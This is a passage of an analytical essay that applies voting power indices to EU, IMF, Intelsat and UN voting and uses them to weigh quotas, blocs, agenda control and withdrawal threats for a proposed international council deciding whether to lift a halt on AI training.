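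A clause with a single set of votes and one quota could give states practically the same power as a double condition, although some coalitions that win under one rule would lose under the other. No such clause reproduces the European Union's current rule exactly, but *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) reports weighted rules whose power indices differ from the EU rule's by less than 0.001 percentage points.

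Requiring a minimum number of members gives states a reason to add members that will vote with them. If two small members always follow A, the three-member condition does not constrain A, and A would have a strong reason to help friendly states join.

### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF is an example of a voting quota chosen to protect one member's veto. Each country gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its financial quota (in special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account), plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up about 5.5% of the total. If basic votes had the same share in the five-member council, A's share would fall from 75% to 72%. A could then no longer decide alone at a quota of three-quarters, but still could at two-thirds.

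The IMF decides most questions by a simple majority, but it requires 70% for some and 85% for the most important. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, so it has a veto whenever the quota is above 83.51%. The next largest member, Japan, has 6.14% and would have a veto only if the quota were above 93.86%.

This veto greatly reduces the IMF's power to act. Kurz's count of the winning coalitions in 2016 implies that only about one coalition in 87,000 had 85% of the votes. That fraction shows how much agreement the rule requires, but it doesn't predict how often proposals fail, because the IMF's members negotiate until they agree and rarely hold formal votes.

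Petróczy asked which quota would make the 191 members' power match their votes most closely. She kept the votes fixed, because changing them is politically difficult, and calculated every member's Banzhaf index at each quota from 50% to 87%. She measured the mismatch in several ways, including the sum of the differences and the largest ratio between any member's power and its votes.

| Quota | US share of votes | US Banzhaf index | Power to act |
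|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.49% | 23.26% | about 50% |
| 58% | 16.49% | 16.93% | 26.2% |
| 85% | 16.49% | 2.90% | about 0.001% |

The best quota was 58% or 59%, depending on the measure of mismatch. At 58%, no country's power differed from its votes by more than about 3% of their value. The Jagiellonian formula gives 60.9%, which is a good approximation for such a lopsided body. (Petróczy's printed version omits the square on the weights, and would give a quota of 100% for any set of votes.)

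The United States gains so much power at a simple majority because the other votes are divided among many small members. In a starker example from Petróczy, one member has 20% of the votes and 100 equal members split the rest. Under a simple majority, the large member's Banzhaf index is 74%. A council on AI with one leading state and dozens of small ones would have the same problem, and a moderately higher quota would reduce it.

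Whether power should match votes is a separate question. A quota of 58% would end the American veto, so the United States would have good reason to block that quota. In a vote to lift a halt, how easily the halt can be lifted may also matter more than how closely power matches votes. At 58%, a quarter of all coalitions could lift it.

### Intelsat and a quota that falls over time

Intelsat's interim rule protected the other members for a limited time. The extra votes that the United States needed fell from 12.5% to 8.5% after 60 days. Forethought explains that the United States could have built a satellite system by itself, but gave up some control in return for the good publicity of an international organisation.

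The same numbers work in the five-member council. At first, A needs another 12.5 votes. Only B can supply them, because C, D and E have 10 between them, so B has a veto. After 60 days A needs 8.5, and C, D and E together are enough. B's Banzhaf index falls from 50% to 36.8%, and B can delay lifting the halt but can no longer block it alone.

A delay helps if B needs time to present evidence or win over C, D or E, but it does little if A has already decided and just waits. Sixty days would also be very short for a dispute about whether AI development had become safe, because the missing evidence might take years to produce. Intelsat's permanent rule later dropped the arrangement and required two-thirds of the votes for substantive decisions.

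### High quotas for a decision that is hard to reverse

If lifting the halt is hard to undo and waiting brings new information, a government can have good reason to vote "no" even when it thinks lifting would probably turn out well. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that development is now safe. In arbitrary units, lifting the halt gains 10 if development is safe and loses 30 if it isn't, so lifting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If another year of research would settle whether development is safe, and the delay loses 1, then waiting and lifting the halt only if the result is good has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

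A sensible government would wait for the research even without a high quota, but a council may not, because some members could gain far more than others from lifting the halt early. A government in today's majority may also prefer to act now rather than learn more if it fears being outvoted once the research is finished. A high quota makes it harder for a temporary majority to lift the halt before the evidence arrives.

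It also protects against honest mistakes. Suppose fifteen governments each have a 70% chance, independently of one another, of judging correctly whether development is safe. In the last column, three of them always vote "no" for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps because the halt holds back a rival.

| Quota | Lifts the halt when development is unsafe | At least once in ten such votes | Lifts it when development is safe | Same, with three permanent opponents |
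|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 5.0% | 40% | 95% | 72% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 72% | 25% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 30% | 1.4% |

Without permanent opponents, the case for a quota of 12 looks strong. That quota nearly eliminates mistaken relaxations, though a justified one takes between three and four attempts on average. The delay is worth accepting if each failed vote adds only a few months.

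But with three permanent opponents, all twelve of the other governments have to vote "yes" at once, which takes about 72 attempts on average. A fourth opponent would make the halt permanent. People would go without medicines and other benefits that more capable AI might have brought, long after the danger had passed. The opponents could demand concessions for their votes, and frustrated states might leave the agreement, which could end the halt in a less orderly way than a vote would.

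The argument for waiting also depends on learning something while we wait. Under a halt on training, researchers can study existing models but can't observe the ones that the halt prevents. If the remaining uncertainty is about those models, another year of waiting may lose as much value as the last one and reveal much less. In the example above, a year that revealed nothing would reduce the value of lifting from 2 to 1.

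A drafter could therefore let the quota fall, as Intelsat did, but over years. With a quota of 12 for the first five years and 10 after that, three permanent opponents could delay a justified relaxation but would no longer make it nearly impossible. But sponsors of a premature relaxation could also wait for the lower quota, so the treaty might lower it only after an agreed programme of safety research is complete.

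The treaty could also make mistakes easier to correct by requiring 12 votes to raise the training limit but only 8 to lower it again, and by allowing only small trial increases at first. If a slightly larger model then proved dangerous, a simple majority could restore the old limit before developers trained a much larger one. This works only while governments can still control the new models, so developers would have to keep the model weights secure until the trial was over.

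## Testing the assumptions behind the indices

Most of the percentages in the tables above come from a model in which each government votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Real governments have interests and allies, and a few could leave the agreement and resume training alone. Critics of voting power indices argue that these differences make the percentages useless or even misleading.

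This criticism doesn't apply to findings that involve no probabilities, such as Luxembourg's lack of power under the 1958 Council's main rule or A's veto in the council with 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 votes. The probability model does affect the claim that B is decisive 18.8% of the time at a quota of 80.

### Coin tosses and real elections

Penrose's argument for the square-root rule assumes that the citizens of each state and the governments in the council all vote as if by coin toss. This assumption is less believable for the citizens. If 100 million people voted by coin toss, the winning side would get less than 50.01% of the vote about 95% of the time, but national elections are almost never that close.

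In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the model against American and European election results. They found that a citizen's chance of being decisive was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root.

Straffin's assumption about correlated votes gives the same pattern when applied to a state's citizens. They all vote "yes" with the same unknown probability $p$, because some proposals are popular with nearly everyone and others with hardly anyone. In a state with $N = 2j+1$ citizens, the chance that the other $2j$ split evenly is

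$$\binom{2j}{j}\int_0^1 p^{j}(1-p)^{j}\,dp=\frac{1}{2j+1}=\frac{1}{N}$$

A citizen in a state of 100 million then has a hundredth of the influence at home that a citizen in a state of 1 million has, instead of a tenth. To make up for this, the larger state would need a hundred times the power in the council, so power should be proportional to population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) describes a richer 2018 model that also leads to proportionality. In that model, citizens of the same state have similar views, different states' views are unrelated, and each government adopts the position of its median citizen. As the council grows, a government's chance of casting the decisive vote approaches its Shapley–Shubik index, so each state's index should be proportional to its population.

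This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the square-root rule to give real citizens equal influence. It doesn't affect the calculations for a council weighted by computing power, because they don't use the part of Penrose's argument about citizens.

The Banzhaf measure's assumption about governments is weaker than it sounds. As Petróczy and Csató explain, each government can have its own probability of voting "yes", so one may be nearly certain to refuse and another nearly certain to agree. The analyst only has to be ignorant of these probabilities, expect them to average one-half, and have no reason to link one government's to another's. The last condition is the doubtful one. Petróczy and Csató think that when some EU countries support a bill, others become more likely to support it, which is partly why they use the Shapley–Shubik index.

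### Judging a constitution or predicting a vote

From 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in a series of articles that power indices leave out what governments want and who writes the proposals they vote on. Moberg, a practitioner, added that EU ministers usually keep negotiating until they reach a consensus, or at least a large majority.

Felsenthal and Machover concede that an index does not measure the influence of known governments on known issues. In 1995, the EU's four largest members had ten votes each, but nobody expected them to have equal influence, since that also depended on diplomatic skill, political weight and how much each government cared about the issue. The treaty could equalise only the power it gave them. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which doesn't make everyone equally successful. Coleman drew the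 same distinction in 1971, writing that his assumptions were suitable for analysing formal power but not for predicting behaviour when more was known about the members.

The index is a tool for judging a constitution, so ignoring the current governments is an advantage. A drafter who based the weights on which governments are friendly today might have to redo them after the next election.

Felsenthal and Machover also answer Moberg by describing the long negotiations before an EU vote as a series of straw polls shaped by the formal rule. A minister who knows that the others can outvote her will settle for less. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Petróczy and Csató cite research from 2004 in which voting power explained as much as 90% of the members' shares of the EU budget, though they accept that the true effect may be smaller. A budget is also something governments can divide among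 themselves, unlike a decision to lift a halt.

Max Albert raised a more philosophical objection in an article subtitled "Measurement without theory". He rejected the principle that possibilities are equally likely if we know of no reason to favour one over another. This principle can give conflicting answers for continuous quantities. If all we know about $p$ is that it lies between 0 and 1, we could treat every value of $p$ as equally likely, which gives a 50% chance that $p$ is below one-half, or every value of $p^2$ as equally likely, which gives 25%. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the Banzhaf measure avoids the problem because a council of $n$ members has a finite list of $2^n$ possible votes.

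Their reply shows that the measure is consistent, but an analyst still has to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely. If these are the possible numbers of "yes" votes instead of the possible combinations of votes, the power to act under the Security Council rule rises from 2.6% to 16.5%. Straffin's version of the Shapley–Shubik index is harder to defend against Albert because $p$, the probability that each member votes "yes", is continuous.

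Felsenthal and Machover also recommend their measure as a long-term forecast, arguing that the EU's future issues and alignments are hard to predict. But a council voting on whether to lift a halt would face much the same question every time, and many governments would have announced their answers. The argument still works well for a drafter deciding what each seat should be worth over decades, but the governments' stated positions are a better guide to whether the halt will survive next month's vote.

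Felsenthal and Machover suggest a middle approach, which is to start from the coin-toss model and add information to it, so that the analyst can see what each addition changes.

### Members that vote as a bloc

Alliances are the easiest thing to add. To test the effect of one, the analyst replaces the allied members with a single member that holds all their votes, then recalculates every member's power.

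In the council with fifteen equal members, where a proposal needs eight votes, suppose five members always vote together. The bloc is decisive whenever between three and seven of the ten outsiders vote "yes", which happens in 912 of the 1,024 ways they can vote, or 89.1%. An outsider is decisive only if there are exactly seven other "yes" votes. These can come from the bloc and two of the nine other outsiders, or from seven of the nine without the bloc, with 36 combinations each. The outsider's Banzhaf measure is therefore 72/1,024, or 7.0%, about a third of its value when everyone votes independently.

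Whether a member gains from joining the bloc depends on how the bloc chooses its position. If it holds an internal majority vote, each member casts the deciding vote when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. Each member's measure in the full council is therefore 37.5% of the bloc's 89.1%, or 33.4%. The table also shows what happens if other members respond by forming their own blocs.

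| Fifteen members, eight votes needed | Each bloc | Each member of a bloc | Each member outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | | | 20.9% |
| One bloc of five | 89.1% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Two blocs of five | 50% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Three blocs of five | 50% | 18.8% | |

The first bloc to form gains a lot of power and the other members lose some, but once a second bloc forms, every member has less power than it had without any blocs.

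Few alliances vote together every time. If the five vote together in 80% of votes and independently in the rest, an outsider's measure is 9.8%, the weighted average of 7.0% (when they vote together) and 20.9% (when they vote independently).

With a quota of ten, a bloc barely changes the outsiders' measure, which goes from 12.2% to 12.4%. But it raises the council's power to act from 15.1% to 31.2%, because large majorities are much more common when five votes move together. A drafter who chose a two-thirds rule to protect the halt would find that proposals to lift it passed about twice as often as the coin-toss model predicts. The bloc can also defeat any such proposal unless all ten outsiders vote for it.

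#### Luxembourg in a Benelux bloc

A null player can gain power by joining a bloc. In *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, Mayer supposes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first settled a common position by majority vote, then cast their five votes together. The 1958 Council becomes [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], in which any three of the four players can pass a proposal. Luxembourg is now decisive if Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which happens half the time, and exactly two of the three large states are in favour, which happens three-eighths of the time. Its Banzhaf measure is therefore 18.75%.

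| | Banzhaf measure, voting separately | With a Benelux bloc | Shapley–Shubik index, voting separately | With a Benelux bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 31.3% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 18.8% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 18.8% | 0 | 10.0% |

Luxembourg's gain comes entirely from Belgium and the Netherlands under the Shapley–Shubik index, but under the Banzhaf measure those two countries lose no power and the large states gain too.

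The three countries did cooperate closely. They agreed on a customs union in 1944, and their joint memorandum of 1955 set off the negotiations that created the Community. Mayer wonders whether Luxembourg accepted a worthless vote because it expected to influence decisions through its neighbours. But the result depends on the internal majority vote. If Belgium and the Netherlands had settled the matter between themselves and told Luxembourg how to vote, Luxembourg would still have had no power.

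The same thing can happen in the five-member council based on computing power. At a quota of 78, E is a null player, while B, C and D each have a measure of 12.5%. If C, D and E form a bloc and decide its position by majority, E's measure rises to 12.5% and C's and D's stay the same. B's measure doubles to 25%, although B has done nothing, because A now has only two possible partners, B and the bloc, instead of three.

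### Blocs in United Nations votes on AI

Past votes can suggest which alliances are worth testing. In late November 2026, the Second Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions and refers to the UN's press release. Two Russian reports, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) and RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), give 42.

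The vote also shows how much depends on how abstentions are treated. The 79 supporters were 58% of those who voted "yes" or "no", but only 41% of the UN's 193 members. The draft would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of the votes cast (91) or a majority of all members (97).

The vote only partly followed familiar blocs. The United States, Britain and the European Union objected to the draft, as did Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand. Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted against it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua had sponsored it with Russia, according to Kommersant. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules, but developing countries did not all vote the same way. Paraguay voted against the draft, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer states to take part in the next global dialogue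 on AI.

Earlier votes divided the UN differently. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) records that the Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the global dialogue by consensus. In a UN vote on the panel's members six months later, only the United States and Paraguay were opposed. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists Russia and North Korea as the only opponents on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows France and Russia on the same side in a vote on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons.

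| Subject | Date | For | Against | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 2024 | 165 | 2 | Russia, North Korea |
| Creating the panel and dialogue | August 2025 | consensus | | |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 2025–26 session | 118 | 9 | France, Russia, North Korea, Israel |
| Members of the panel | February 2026 | 117 | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
| Russian draft on AI governance | November 2026 | 79 | 57 | United States, Japan, Norway, Paraguay |

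The EU is a plausible bloc on AI governance, where Ireland spoke for all its members in November, but it did not vote as one on the nuclear command resolution. Only nine states, including France, voted against that resolution, so at least 18 of the EU's 27 members did not vote with France. The United States and Europe were on the same side in November 2026 but not in February.

The November vote may also be weak evidence of governments' views on AI itself. Canada described its objections as mainly procedural, and EconoTimes reports that the EU accused the draft of trying to influence a separate UN process before its discussions had begun. According to Russia's account in RAPSI, the negotiators removed the most disputed passages after complaints about parallel negotiations, selective quotation and too much attention to open-source technology. A drafter could not use these disputes to predict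 how a government would vote on a tenfold increase in a training limit.

The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a fifteen-member council in which the United States, Britain and France have reserved seats. If two of their allies won elected seats, they could form the bloc of five in the calculation above. The November vote makes that bloc plausible enough to test, but the nuclear vote is a good reason to also run the calculation without France.

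### Who decides what the council votes on

The same draft lets the council vote on a change to the training limit only after the director-general has proposed one. An ordinary table of the fifteen members' power omits the director-general, but an analyst can add them as a sixteenth player with a veto.

| Eight of fifteen votes needed | Members can propose | Only the director-general can propose |
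|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 50% | 25% |
| Director-general's Banzhaf measure | | 50% |
| Each member's Banzhaf measure | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Each member's power to block | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Each member's power to initiate | 20.9% | 7.0% |

The members' Banzhaf *index*, if calculated for the council alone, would not show this, because each member still has one-fifteenth of the members' total. The director-general has almost five times the power of any member government. If an expert panel also had to certify that development was safe, it would be a seventeenth player with a veto, and the power to act would halve again to 12.5%.

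This calculation covers only the power to withhold a proposal. The director-general, who writes the proposal, can also choose what is in it. Suppose seven governments want to raise the limit more than tenfold, one wants exactly tenfold and seven want less. Each prefers whichever limit is closer to its ideal by ratio. If the council can only accept or reject, the director-general can get a ninetyfold increase, because that is slightly closer to the eighth government's ideal than no increase. A director-general who prefers a twofold increase can get that instead. If eight members could amend the proposal, the council would choose a tenfold increase in both cases.

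The eighth government casts the decisive vote here, but its preference has no effect on the limit. Napel and Widgrén, in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, identify this as the main reason indices can mismeasure power when someone else sets the agenda. They studied a procedure in which the European Commission makes a proposal and the Council can accept it by qualified majority, reject it, or amend it unanimously. They worked out what each side would do if it anticipated the other's moves, then measured how far a change in one government's preferences would change the outcome.

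Their results partly support both sides of the dispute with Garrett and Tsebelis. If the Commission's preferences vary independently in the same way as the governments' do, the members' shares of power are close to those that the traditional indices give. If the Commission instead shares the views of the Council's median member, the shares differ substantially from those indices, and the effects differ between large and small states. Petróczy and Csató summarise another approach, by Kleinowski, which accounts for the Commission's role in setting the agenda by excluding some coalitions.

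For a council on AI, the indices' accuracy therefore depends on how the director-general is appointed. A director-general who answers to the council's middle-ground members would be close to the case in which the indices do badly. The power to withhold proposals also matters. Napel and Widgrén note that the EU's Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission can respond by proposing no change. To check the director-general's power, a drafter could let a fixed number of members put their own proposal to a vote, and let the council amend any proposal by the same majority it needs to pass one.

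### Payments, threats and withdrawal

Governments can also change one another's votes. Felsenthal and Machover observe that this gets harder the further apart two governments are and the more strongly the target government feels about the issue. The easiest votes to change are those of governments that don't much care. Here, those might be states with no AI industry and no great fear of AI.

The table shows the chance that a proposal to lift the halt passes if its sponsor has bought a few "yes" votes in advance and the other members vote independently, each equally likely to vote "yes" or "no".

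| Votes secured in advance | 8 of 15 needed | 10 of 15 needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% |
| One | 60% | 21% |
| Three | 81% | 39% |
| Five | 95% | 62% |

A sponsor could offer chips, loans or access to its models in exchange for votes. A secret ballot would make such deals riskier because, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, nobody could check that the members had voted as agreed. But it would also stop citizens and parliaments from learning how their own government had voted on such an important question.

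Threats to withdraw matter most when the state making them could resume training alone, as the United States or China could. An analyst can examine the extreme case with a second voting game. Suppose the council needs ten of fifteen votes to lift the halt, the United States and China would each leave if they voted to lift it and lost, and either one's departure would end the halt in practice. The halt then ends if either of them wants it to, or if ten of the other thirteen members do. If each member decides by coin toss, the chance of this is 76%, compared with 15% under the written rule. The Banzhaf measure rises from 12.2% to 47.7% for each of the two powers and falls from 12.2% to 1.3% for each of the other members.

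That case is too pessimistic if a state would lose a lot by leaving. If the other parties can enforce the withdrawal terms in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts, a state that leaves has no large clusters of chips to train on for some time, so its threat to leave is much less convincing. Finke's shorter notice period offers less protection. Withdrawal terms can do more to preserve the smaller members' power than a few extra votes would.

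Threats also upset the apparent equality of the United States and China in the two-member council. The country ahead in AI would presumably have less to lose if the halt collapsed, so it could demand more for its continued cooperation. This could affect the terms on which the halt ended without either government casting a vote.

### Tests to report beside an index

Even when the model is right, an index can miss a large change in the rule. Petróczy and Csató found that different quotas could raise the EU Council's power to act from 13.2% to 30.1% without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 5.5% of its value. Anyone who publishes indices for a lifting vote should report these results with them:

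1. The veto players, the null players, and the smallest groups that can lift the halt or block its lifting, none of which depend on coin tosses.
2. The power to act, and each member's power to block and to initiate, with independent votes and again with votes that move together.
3. Everyone's power with each plausible bloc, the past votes that make the bloc plausible, and the effect of a rival bloc.
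4. The game with every secretariat or expert panel whose approval is necessary added as a player, together with the rule for amending proposals.
5. The chance of lifting the halt if one state secures one, three or five other votes.
6. The game that results if each state able to resume training alone would leave rather than lose, with the notice period and the penalties for leaving.
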